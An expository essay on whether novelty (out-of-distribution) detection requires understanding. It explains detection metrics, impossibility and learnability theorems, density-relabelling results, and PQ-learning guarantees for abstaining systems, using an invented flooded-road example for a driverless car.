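# Does detecting novelty require the understanding it is meant to replace?

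## The argument and the terms it uses

Novelty detection means deciding whether an input to a computer system resembles the data the system learned from. Machine-learning researchers mostly call it out-of-distribution detection. A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The system then stops, declines to answer or hands over to a person, which researchers call abstention.

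Novelty detection exists because systems that learn from examples often return wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore recommends sending such inputs to human review or some other fallback. Safety engineers have another reason to want it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that traditional safety assurance needs most of the safety knowledge in advance. Nobody can supply that for a car on public streets. A detector seems to avoid this problem because its designers collect examples of normal operation and draw a boundary around them, without having to list what might lie outside. In principle, it can then flag even a hazard that nobody had thought of.

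Many novelty detectors can be added to a finished model without retraining it. The hope is that a system could work safely among things it does not understand, provided it can tell that they are unfamiliar. In this debate, understanding means being able to tell what follows from a situation and which of its properties matter for the task.

### Terms and measures

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers before producing an output. This list is called the input's representation, or embedding, and a property of the input that it records is called a feature. When two different inputs have the same or nearly the same representation, researchers call this feature collapse.

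An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution if it comes from the same one. One kind of difference is a covariate shift, in which known things appear under changed conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The other is a semantic shift, in which a new kind of thing appears, as when a classifier for cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. The airplane is far novelty for that classifier because it hardly resembles the training data. A wolf would be near novelty because it resembles a dog.

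The worst case is the unknown unknown, a situation that the system's designers did not foresee and that the system confidently gets wrong. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the dogs from the cats in these pictures, so the classifier may learn only colour and then confidently label a white dog a cat.

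AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two numbers that dominate the published results. It is the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose a detector gives 100 familiar inputs the scores 1 to 100. It gives six novel inputs a score of 120 and four others a score of 90.5. Each of the six scores higher than all 100 familiar inputs, and each of the four scores higher than 90 of them. The novel input therefore scores higher in 960 of the 1,000 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses this scale, on which guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

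FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. In the example, that threshold falls between 95 and 96, so the detector accepts the four novel inputs at 90.5 and FPR@95 is 40%. The detector misses four in ten novel inputs despite its high AUROC of 0.96. FPR stands for false positive rate, a confusing name that follows the convention of *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), where "positive" means familiar. For safety purposes, it is a miss rate. Both FPR@95 and AUROC count a harmless novel input the same as a lethal one.

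### The argument in steps

The case against detection as a substitute for understanding runs as follows.

1. A detector computes its score from a representation of the input.
2. Inputs with the same representation therefore get the same score.
3. Training keeps in the representation what was useful for training, and may drop the rest.
4. A dangerous novelty may differ from familiar situations only in what training dropped.
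5. So a detector can flag that novelty only if the representation already encodes the relevant feature.
6. So detection is no cheap substitute for understanding.

Step 1 is close to true by definition. If a detector works on raw camera pixels, those pixels are its representation, and it is limited by what the camera records. Step 2 is a matter of logic, since a fixed formula returns the same result for the same numbers. If the representations are only nearly equal, the step also requires that the score change gradually, as most scores in use do. A cleverer formula does not help. Some detectors measure how far a representation lies from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about its label, but the classifier computes its confidence from the same features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*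 that both kinds of detector fail where the features of novel and familiar inputs overlap.

Step 3, about what training keeps, is an empirical claim. Li and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it with the example of a network that learns only to tell cars from trucks. Learning what distinguishes a dog from either would not help with that task, however obvious the difference is to a person. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) goes further and argues that image classifiers mostly respond to the absence of known features rather than the presence of new ones.

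Training sometimes directly rewards feature collapse, in which a network loses distinctions between inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that adds a distance-sensitive estimate of uncertainty on top of a network's features. The method's training objective has one term for fitting the data and one that penalises complexity. Once the fit stops improving, training can still reduce the penalty by shrinking the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training points, which goes to zero as the points' features become more alike. One version of the method classified small photographs of animals and vehicles with 93.6% accuracy, but its AUROC for telling them from photographs of house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. A second version had almost the same accuracy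 and an AUROC of 0.876. The damage therefore varies a good deal between designs, and measuring accuracy on the task does not reveal it.

Step 4 is also an empirical claim, but about the world rather than the network. One can easily construct a danger that differs from familiar things only in some discarded property. It is much harder to say how often such dangers actually occur, and a detector that fails only on contrived cases might still be worth having.

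Step 5 follows from step 2, but it requires only that the representation differ in some way between the dangerous input and the familiar ones. The representation need not contain a number that stands for the danger, since any correlate of the danger is enough. If the dangerous input shares its representation with some familiar ones, a detector could still catch it by flagging them all, but then the system would also stop on ordinary days.

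Step 6 does not follow from step 5 alone. It also requires a premise about what it takes to get the right feature into the representation, and people who accept all the earlier steps can disagree about that premise.

### An invented flood

The following case is invented, numbers included, though floods have troubled real driverless cars.

Suppose a car records the road surface as a single number. Readings on dry asphalt have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A flooded stretch reads 0.82, which is 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. If the dry readings are normally distributed, about 69% of them lie further from the mean than the flood reading does, so the flood looks typical by this measure. Any threshold low enough to flag the flood would also stop the car on most dry streets.

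The detector could also use a second number, the difference between the height of the surface and the height on a stored map. On dry road, this difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 cm. Water 30 cm deep would be 15 standard deviations from the mean, so the detector would flag it at once.

The car needed only one feature to detect that the flooded road was unusual, without a theory of water or any pictures of floods. But someone had to know that water depth matters, or at least that a road surface should be where the map shows it, and had to fit the sensor and store the map beforehand.

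### Three claims of different strength

Writers on the subject slide easily between three conclusions.

The weak claim, step 5 of the argument, is that detection needs the relevant features in the representation. This is hard to deny. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume it in their method for finding a model's unknown unknowns. They write that no learning algorithm will do better than blind search unless the available features characterise those errors.

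The middle claim is that detection also needs knowledge of which differences matter. Recording everything to avoid this requirement backfires, as *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) explains with the example of stones in a mine. One stone is the largest, another the hardest, a third the softest, and the more attributes a ranking of oddity takes into account, the less it responds to any one of them. In the paper's simplified model, all attributes are independent and normally distributed, and the anomaly is unusual in only one. The gap between the share of anomalies flagged and the share of normal inputs flagged then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes.

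To gauge the size of the effect, suppose the car takes 10,000 further readings unrelated to water, every reading is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and each stretch of road is scored by the sum of its squared deviations. Dry road now scores about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. The flood adds 15², or 225, which is only 1.6 standard deviations. At a threshold that accepts 95% of dry road, roughly half of such floods would be accepted as dry road.

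That result depends on the score, however. A detector that scored only the most extreme reading could set its threshold near 4.6 standard deviations, still accept 95% of dry road, and catch the flood easily, because water depth has its own reading. If the same difference were spread evenly over all 10,000 readings, each would move by 0.15 standard deviations, and no check of single readings would catch it. So the knowledge of what matters can be implicit in how the features are laid out, as well as in which ones the designers chose.

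The middle claim can be stated more generally. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible score for separating two sources of data, which is the probability of the input under the novel source divided by its probability under the familiar one. Examples of normal operation supply only the denominator, because the numerator describes what the novelties will be like. The familiar data also can't settle which departures count, because that depends on what the operator wants. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) notes that a face that differs from the rest in age may be an anomaly to one operator and irrelevant to another.

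This knowledge can be modest. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) gives the example of security video, where the designers assumed that trouble would show up as an unusual type of object, speed or human pose. They measured those attributes, applied standard scoring, and got the best results on the three most popular test sets. Hoshen finds no such shortcut for scientific discovery, because nobody can say beforehand which attribute the next discovery will appear in.

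The strong claim is that detection needs as much understanding as acting well does. The flood example counts against it, at least for one hazard at a time. The car with the height reading stops at the water, even though it cannot work out how deep it can safely wade or which street to take instead. A defender of the strong claim would answer that roads have other dangers. The height reading misses a sheet of ice 2 mm thick, which is 0.1 standard deviations away, and flags a harmless new speed bump of 10 cm, which is 5 standard deviations away. Each further danger may need another feature, and anyone who could choose them all in advance would have to understand roads about as well as a good driver does. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether a few general features cover most dangers or each danger needs its own.

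### The replies

Defenders of detection have five main replies. The first appeals to general features, which a network learns from broad data before and independently of the task, and which may already record whatever a new danger changes. The second is distance guarantees, which constrain the network so that it cannot represent distinct inputs as the same. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) sets out this approach. The third is a separate monitor, which takes the decision away from the model that acts. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026), a model that handles images and text describes an object under instructions selected by an external detector rather than by the model's own stated confidence. The fourth is watching outcomes, which means comparing what happens with what the system's training would predict.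 A car could then react to unexpected drag on its wheels even if the water had looked like asphalt. The fifth is asking for help, where the system passes doubtful cases to an expert who can supply the understanding it lacks.

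## Mathematical limits on detecting the unfamiliar

All five replies add something to the examples of normal operation. Several theorems show why those examples are not enough by themselves and give some idea of how much a designer has to add.

### Every detector misses some novelty

A no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that no method beats guessing on every problem. In novelty detection, for any fixed detector and any fixed source of familiar inputs, there is some source of novel inputs, or out-distribution, on which the detector does no better than guessing. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which out-distributions are relevant. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, give a proof only a few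 lines long.

A detector divides all possible inputs into those it flags and those it accepts. Let *a* be the share of familiar inputs that it flags, and *b* the share of novel inputs that it flags. Suppose half of all inputs are familiar and half are novel. The detector errs when it flags a familiar input or accepts a novel one, so its error rate is

½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½(1 + *a* − *b*).

Guessing has an error rate of ½, so the detector beats guessing only if *b* is larger than *a*. The detector and the familiar source determine *a*, but the novel source can be anything, including one that produces flagged inputs no more often than the familiar source does. In that case, *b* is at most *a*, and the error rate is at least ½. For example, if a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and the novel source never produces a flagged input, the error rate is 52.5%.

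The proof also holds when the novel source is an exact copy of the familiar one, but failing to separate identical things is not a fault in a detector. The proof matters more when novel inputs differ from familiar ones and the detector still accepts them. Floods produce such inputs for the invented car with its single reading of the road surface, and thin ice does so even when the height reading is added.

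Seleznova and colleagues respond to their own theorem by proposing that a detector should only have to find the support of the familiar source, meaning the set of inputs that the source can produce at all. A detector that flagged exactly the inputs outside the support would make no mistakes on any novel source that stayed outside it. The theorem would still hold, but its bad cases would be novel sources that produce familiar inputs, and the proposal no longer counts those inputs as novel. They also have a practical reason for the proposal. If "novel" means "more probable under the novel source than under the familiar one", the same input can be novel or familiar depending on the novel source, although the model's answer to it never changes. They therefore take the familiar inputs to be those that the model can classify correctly.

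This makes the goal clearer but no easier to reach. The operator wanted the detector precisely to identify which inputs a model can classify correctly, and a finite sample does not show where the support of the distribution it came from ends.

Seleznova and colleagues get a partial guarantee from the geometry of a representation. Suppose each input becomes a point in three-dimensional space, and the familiar inputs all lie in one plane through the origin. Any input whose point lies off the plane is then certain to be novel, provided the features vary continuously with the input. An input in the plane may be familiar or novel. The number of novel inputs the method detects therefore depends on the features. If the familiar points span all three dimensions, no such plane exists and the method detects nothing. In the ideal case, all familiar inputs lie in the plane and all novel inputs lie outside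 it, but then the features themselves already separate the novel inputs from the familiar ones.

### Rarity depends on the coordinates

Treating rare inputs as novel seems like an assumption anyone could accept, because nobody has to say which differences matter. A designer fits a density model, which estimates how much probability per unit of length, area or volume the familiar source puts on each small region of possible inputs. The detector then flags inputs where the density is low.

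In practice, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles did not flag photographs of house numbers as outliers. Density models sometimes even give novel images a higher density than the images they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the models' estimates. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that a model without errors could fail too.

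Their argument rests on a standard formula. Density is probability per unit of length, so it depends on how one measures length. Suppose an invertible function *f* relabels every reading *x* as *f*(*x*). The new density is the old one divided by the slope of the function:

new density at *f*(*x*) = old density at *x* ÷ |*f*′(*x*)|.

Relabelling loses no information, since anyone can convert the new readings back into the old ones.

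Suppose a reading follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, so by this measure a reading of 0 is about 90 times as typical as a reading of 3. The axis can be relabeled with a smooth function whose slope is 1 at 0 and falls to 0.001 at 3. This divides the density at each point by the slope there, so the density at the first point stays at 0.399 and the density at the second becomes 0.0044 ÷ 0.001, or about 4.4. By the same measure, the original reading of 3 is now about 11 times as typical as the original reading of 0.

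Relabelling does not change the readings. About 0.009% of them lie between 2.99 and 3.01, and the same 0.009% lie in the relabelled interval. That interval is a thousand times shorter, so the probability density in it is a thousand times higher.

Relabelling each reading as the share of readings below it, which statisticians call the cumulative transform, removes the differences in density. The reading 0 becomes 0.5, and the reading 3 becomes 0.9987. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and every point is equally typical. The value 0.9987 is still very near the end of the scale, but someone has to decide that this matters, because nearness to the end is a different criterion from low density.

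Le Lan and Dinh prove two more general results:

- For almost any ranking of the inputs that one cares to name, some relabelling produces densities in that order, and it needs to change only one coordinate of the input.
- In two or more dimensions, a relabelling can exchange the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

The second result matters because many methods train a network to produce representations with a known distribution, often a normal distribution. Knowing that distribution perfectly is still not enough to identify which inputs are anomalies.

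Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely scramble the coordinates on purpose before running a detector, but ordinary choices also stretch and squeeze the axes. For example, the centre of a three-dimensional normal distribution has the highest density in the usual *x*, *y*, *z* coordinates, but zero density in coordinates that give a distance from the centre and two angles. Camera settings and image processing change the coordinates of pictures in less obvious ways.

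Le Lan and Dinh also construct a picture in which a detector with a perfect density model of ordinary pixel values misses the pixels a person would find odd. Nearly all the pixels are black or close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. However, the blackish pixels are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour range as the white ones, so both have about the same density. The detector flags only the dark grey pixels, which a person would hardly notice.

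Dividing the familiar density by a guess at the novel one fixes this, because relabelling changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels. In the normal example, suppose we guess that anomalies are spread evenly from −10 to 10, with a density of 0.05. The ratio at 3 is 0.0044 ÷ 0.05, or about 0.09. After the relabelling it is 4.4 ÷ 50, again about 0.09.

The designer still has to guess how anomalies are distributed, but a designer who uses density alone also makes such a guess, without noticing it. Le Lan and Dinh, drawing on the machine-learning researcher Christopher Bishop, point out that scoring by density alone is the same as assuming that anomalies are spread evenly in whatever coordinates are in use.

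Le Lan and Dinh dispute Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the original failures, which they say assumes that the familiar and novel sources never produce the same image. Under that assumption, a perfect model would give every novel image a density of zero, so a high density can only be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both sources. Estimation error still seems the more likely explanation for the house numbers, because a house number is so unlike a picture of an animal or a vehicle that a little noise would give it only a minute density. Le Lan and Dinh's result applies more strongly to novelties that the familiar source might occasionally produce, which include many of the dangerous ones.

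### Counting shared properties

The same difficulty arises when things are described by yes-or-no properties, which cannot be rescaled. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved what he called the ugly duckling theorem, set out in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969). It shows that if all properties count equally, every pair of different things has the same number of properties in common. An ugly duckling is then as similar to a swan as two different swans are to each other.

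A small case shows how the counting works. Suppose a car records only whether the road is dark or bright, and whether its surface is at the height stored on the map. It can then distinguish four kinds of road:

- ordinary dry road (dark, at the mapped height)
- sunlit dry road (bright, at the mapped height)
- flooded road (dark, above the mapped height)
- snowdrift (bright, above the mapped height)

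A property is any way of dividing these four kinds into those that have it and those that lack it. Each kind can either have a property or lack it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties. Ordinary road and flooded road share 2 × 2 = 4 of these, because both must have the property while each of the other two kinds may have it or lack it. Ordinary road also shares 4 properties with sunlit road and 4 with a snowdrift. By this measure, flooded road, sunlit road and a snowdrift are all equally similar to ordinary road.

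Which properties are simple depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. Most people will feel that the count is unfair, because the 16 properties include "dark exactly when at the mapped height", which ordinary road shares with a snowdrift. That sounds contrived, while "at the mapped height" sounds like a real property. But a language could have a word for "dark" and a word for the contrived property, say "matched", and no word for height. Its speakers would have to describe the mapped height as "dark exactly when matched", and that would sound contrived to them.

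The philosopher Nelson Goodman had used an argument of this form about colour words in the 1950s. In his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), he was equally suspicious of similarity in general, using airport luggage as an example. An onlooker might group the bags by shape and colour, while a pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about their destination and owner. Which bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and why. Likewise, "unfamiliar" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen which features to compare and how much each one counts.

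Detectors can still work despite these limits. Every real detector has sensors that record only some things and a score that gives some readings more weight than others, so Watanabe's case of sixteen equal properties never arises in practice. Watanabe and Goodman show that the weights cannot come from the data themselves. Even a designer who uses raw camera pixels has chosen a set of weights.

### Learning from familiar examples alone

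Even after the designer has chosen the features, it is unclear how well a learner can find the boundary between familiar and novel when all its examples are familiar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, using the theory of probably approximately correct learning. Under this theory, a learner succeeds if its error gets close to the best achievable as the number of examples grows. For detection, it has to do so for every pair of familiar and novel sources in the collection the designer considers possible.

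If the collection contains every possible pair of familiar and novel sources, the learner fails, because in some pairs both sources can produce the same readings. A rule can avoid errors on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or on novel inputs by flagging everything, but no rule can do both when the sources overlap. The best compromise depends on what the novel inputs look like and how common they are, and the learner has no examples of them.

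Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, learning can remain impossible for models with a finite VC dimension. VC dimension is a standard measure of how complicated a boundary a type of model can draw, and in ordinary classification a finite value normally means that learning is possible. Similar impossibility results hold when the learner is judged by its AUROC instead of its error rate.

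Fang and colleagues also found that a learner can succeed by memorising if the sources never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the models are flexible enough. This offers limited reassurance, since even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible versions.

Another of their conditions, closer to practice, applies when the designer considers only a finite number of familiar sources, with inputs in a bounded range. Detection is then learnable exactly when each familiar source has a single rule that is nearly the best both for its own inputs and for every novel source that might come with it. If so, the excess error shrinks at close to 1/√*n* for *n* examples, so four times as many examples roughly halve it. But whether such a rule exists depends partly on the novel sources, so familiar examples alone cannot confirm it.

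They argue that detectors can learn to recognize images far from their training data if both content and style differ clearly. They also conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this picture too pessimistic and distinguish two kinds of success. Under uniform learning, a single number of examples, set in advance, is enough for every pair of sources in the collection. For example, a company could promise that a million kilometres of driving will be enough in any city. Under non-uniform learning, the learner still eventually stops with a good detector, but how long it takes depends on the city, and no limit holds for all cities. Their results depend on what the designer is allowed to assume.

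| What the designer assumes | Does the learner eventually succeed? | Can someone name the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, under the same extra condition |
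| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| They never overlap, the familiar region is convex, and no familiar probability sits on its edge | Yes | No, even with a region of known size |

The failure in the top row occurs even with very simple rules. Garov and Chaudhuri use a family of problems in which the right rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. A learner cannot tell from any finite sample of familiar numbers which number is excluded, so a cautious learner has to reject almost everything it has not seen, including most familiar inputs. They also prove that if a share α of inputs is novel, no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair. When 10% of inputs are novel, this limit is 9%, barely below the 10% error from accepting everything.

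If the learner knows the minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs, it can draw a ball of that radius around each familiar example and accept whatever falls inside a ball. No novel input can fall inside one. The learner then keeps collecting examples until nearly all new familiar ones land in balls it has already drawn. If the familiar inputs could be scattered over a region of any size, nobody can say beforehand how long that will take.

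Gradual change in density helps detection for a related reason. If the density of novel inputs is zero at a familiar example and can rise only slowly, novel inputs must be rare near that example. This makes it possible to detect some near novelty, for which theory had previously offered little.

A convex region contains every point between any two of its points, so a learner can safely accept everything that lies between its examples. This approach fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the rim of a disc. A polygon drawn through any finite number of points on the rim contains almost none of the other rim points, so the detector keeps stopping on familiar inputs. The last row of the table excludes such cases.

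Even when detection is learnable, it can be impractical in high dimensions. If the familiar inputs fill a region ten times as wide as the gap, covering it takes on the order of a hundred balls in two dimensions and 10^20 in twenty. Real data usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, and Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data and test sets have convenient properties of this sort. They leave that question to future work.

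### How much the assumptions demand

The assumptions in these theorems are modest in one respect, because a gap is a single number. Suppose the height of dry road never differs from the map by more than 6 cm, and a designer assumes that dangers begin at a difference of 20 cm. The gap is then 14 cm, and the learner can find a good detector without knowing anything about water, engines or drowning. So the theorems support the middle claim, that detection needs some knowledge of which differences matter, but not the strong claim, that it needs as much understanding as acting well does. A similar no-free-lunch theorem applies to ordinary classification, and people don't conclude from it that a network must understand dogs to label them.

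But the gap has to exist in the representation that the detector uses. If it does not, no number of examples will create one. The car's height reading provides a gap for deep water but not for thin ice, so the theorem does not apply on an icy street because its assumption is false there. The mathematics takes the representation as given. It does not establish what is needed to build one in which the dangerous novelties lie far from everything familiar, or whether a few general features would be enough for most dangers.

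The other weakness of the impossibility results is that they concern worst cases. The no-free-lunch proof chooses the novel source after the detector is fixed, so that the source avoids exactly what the detector flags, but floods are not selected to evade a detector.

Attackers are an exception, because they can study a detector before choosing what to show it. Seleznova and colleagues cite earlier work that crafted novel inputs to imitate familiar ones in a network's inner layers, and Le Lan and Dinh warn that their construction would let a bad actor manipulate the results without touching the trained model. A milder effect occurs even without an attacker. Once engineers have dealt with the hazards a detector flags, the remaining hazards are mostly ones it misses, so the failures that still occur will resemble the worst case more than a random sample of novelties would.

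## Mathematical guarantees for systems that abstain or ask for help

The no-free-lunch results apply to detectors that have seen only familiar inputs. A learner can do much better if it also receives a batch of the new inputs, even without the right answers to them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Beyond Perturbations* for new inputs of any kind, including ones an attacker picks with full knowledge of the system. In theory, this is the strongest reply to the argument that detection needs understanding, because the learner does not have to work out what the new inputs are.

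### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the source of the training inputs P and the source of later inputs Q. Each input has a yes-or-no label, such as "safe to drive" or "not safe", and the same true rule sets the labels under both sources. The learner is given a class of rules that includes the true one, but not told which it is. It also receives *n* labelled inputs from P and *n* unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer, and the classifier abstains on all other inputs.

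Two rates measure the result:

- the error rate on Q, which is the chance that the system answers an input from Q and gets it wrong
- the rejection rate on P, which is the chance that the system abstains on an input from P

A learner PQ-learns the class if, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class, the two rates add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time and the number of examples it uses must be at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

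No method can guarantee few rejections on Q, so the limit applies to rejections on P, even though the operator cares about Q. If the two sources have no inputs in common, the training labels may give no information about Q, in which case the right response is to abstain on everything. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between the sources. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of inputs under P and Q. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never overlap.

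### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their guarantee with an algorithm called Rejectron, which works as follows.

1. Fit a classifier to the labelled training data. It makes no training errors, because the class contains a rule that makes none.
2. Search the class for a rival rule. The rival must agree with the classifier on every training example and disagree with it on as many as possible of the new inputs that the system would still answer.
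3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs, abstain wherever the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Suppose the class for the invented car contains every rule of the form "drive if the road surface is between *a* and *b* centimetres above the map". The training readings run from −6 to 6 cm, all labelled "safe", and the classifier is "drive at any height". The car then receives 1,000 unlabelled readings from a wetter city, 50 of them near 30 cm. The rule "drive only between −6 and 6 cm" fits the training data equally well but gives a different answer on those 50 readings, or 5%. This exceeds an ε of 2%, so the car will abstain outside the range from −6 to 6 cm. Every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer inside that range, so the algorithm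 then stops.

The car abstains there because its training data do not settle the question, so it will also stop at harmless speed bumps.

The general proof uses the fact that the true rule is itself a possible rival, because it agrees with the classifier on all the training data. If the classifier still got more than a share ε of the new inputs wrong, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would find either the true rule or a rival that disagrees even more. So the algorithm cannot stop until the share of errors is at most ε. It also never abstains on a training example, because every rival agrees with the classifier there, so given enough examples it will seldom abstain on fresh inputs from P.

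### How many examples it takes

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's rejection rate on P is at most ε\* and its error rate on Q is at most 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

and *d* is the VC dimension of the class. A flat boundary in a space of nine measurements has a VC dimension of 10. For that class and δ = 1%, the formula gives these limits:

| Labelled examples, and as many unlabelled | Rejection rate on P | Error rate on Q |
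|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 19.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 60,000,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

These are worst-case limits, and real performance could be far better. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can bring the sum of the two rates below the order of √(*d*/*n*). In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error falls roughly as *d*/*n*. Halving the rates therefore takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

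The bigger problem for safety is that the guarantee limits the share of errors, not their severity. If only 10 of the 1,000 readings in the wetter city came from floods, the rival would disagree on 1% of them. That is below the 2% threshold, so the algorithm would stop at once and the car would drive into every flood. A smaller ε would help, but it would require more examples or more abstentions on dry road. Catching a hazard that appears on one street in 100,000 would require a very small ε.

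### Attackers and repeated mistakes

A version of the guarantee also covers attackers. The learner first fits its classifier, then the attacker inspects it and chooses the whole batch of new inputs. The learner is protected because it decides where to abstain only after receiving the batch. A system that decides this beforehand has no defence against an attacker who finds one input it gets wrong and sends that input thousands of times.

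Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. For the attack, they found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns when to abstain without seeing the new inputs, had an error rate of 76.78% on a test set that was half ordinary letters and half attack images. On a natural test set that was half capitals, its error rate was only 0.81%. A simple method related to Rejectron, which learns to tell the training images from the new batch and abstains on what is clearly new, had low error on both test sets while rejecting few ordinary letters. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and handwritten letters are very different from street scenes.

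A batch of inputs can also reveal a novelty that no single input would. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, where each scan might look ordinary but a dense cluster of similar ones is suspicious. Discovering this days later is still useful to a hospital, but detection that waits for a batch comes too late for the first car that reaches a flooded underpass.

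### When no rule in the class is exactly right

The results so far assume that the class contains a perfect rule. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class may be wrong on a share η of inputs under both sources, no learner can guarantee both rates below √(η/8), no matter how many examples it has. For η = 1%, that limit is about 3.5%, more than three times η.

### Computing the answer, and paying for abstention

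Rejectron's search for rivals is hard to compute. In effect, it gives each new input the opposite of the classifier's label and looks for the rule that best fits this artificial data. For many classes of rules, nobody knows a fast way to find the best fit to arbitrarily labelled data.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an algorithm called Slice-and-Dice that requires less. It divides the inputs by the label the classifier gives them. Within each part, it repeatedly trains a second classifier to pick out inputs that clearly come from Q while avoiding inputs from P. The system abstains on the inputs this second classifier picks.

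The division is necessary. Suppose every possible rule is a straight line through the centre of a compass, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The training data contain only the points east and west, and the new inputs also include north and south. The training labels don't determine how to label north and south, so the system should abstain there. But every line through the centre separates opposite points, so no line can have east and west on one side and north and south on the other. After the division, the "yes" part might contain only east and north, which a line can separate. The classifier for the task therefore helps to detect the new points, even though it cannot reliably label them.

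Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, in which a learner must almost never make one kind of error, even if the data contain arbitrary noise. They also give evidence that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning. Ordinary learners easily handle conjunctions, which are rules such as "safe if the road is dry and level and lit", but a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

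None of this assigns a loss to abstention. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of 0.3. With a million examples of each kind and a VC dimension of 10, the error rate on Q is at most 6.8%. If the total variation distance between the sources is 0.2, the system abstains on at most 23.4% of new inputs, which is 3.4% plus 20%. The average loss is then at most 0.068 + 0.3 × 0.234, or about 0.14, compared with 0.3 for a system that always abstains. As the distance grows, the limit on abstentions rises towards 100% and the guaranteed advantage disappears. Using a fixed loss for abstention is a simplification, since stopping has sometimes been harmful in itself.

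### Stopping in the middle of a task

Unlike a system that answers separate questions, a car affects what it encounters next with each action, so an early mistake can take it somewhere it has no training for. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, May 2026) extended PQ learning to this case.

Their learner imitates an expert. It has recordings from a training environment of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took. From a test environment, where the same actions may have different effects, it has recordings of the situations only. Goel and colleagues compare this to a company that has full sensor data from its own fleet but only dashcam videos from a new city, which show where good drivers went but not how they steered. The learner must produce a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) and another rule for when to stop. It should rarely stop in the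 training environment, and in the test environment it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

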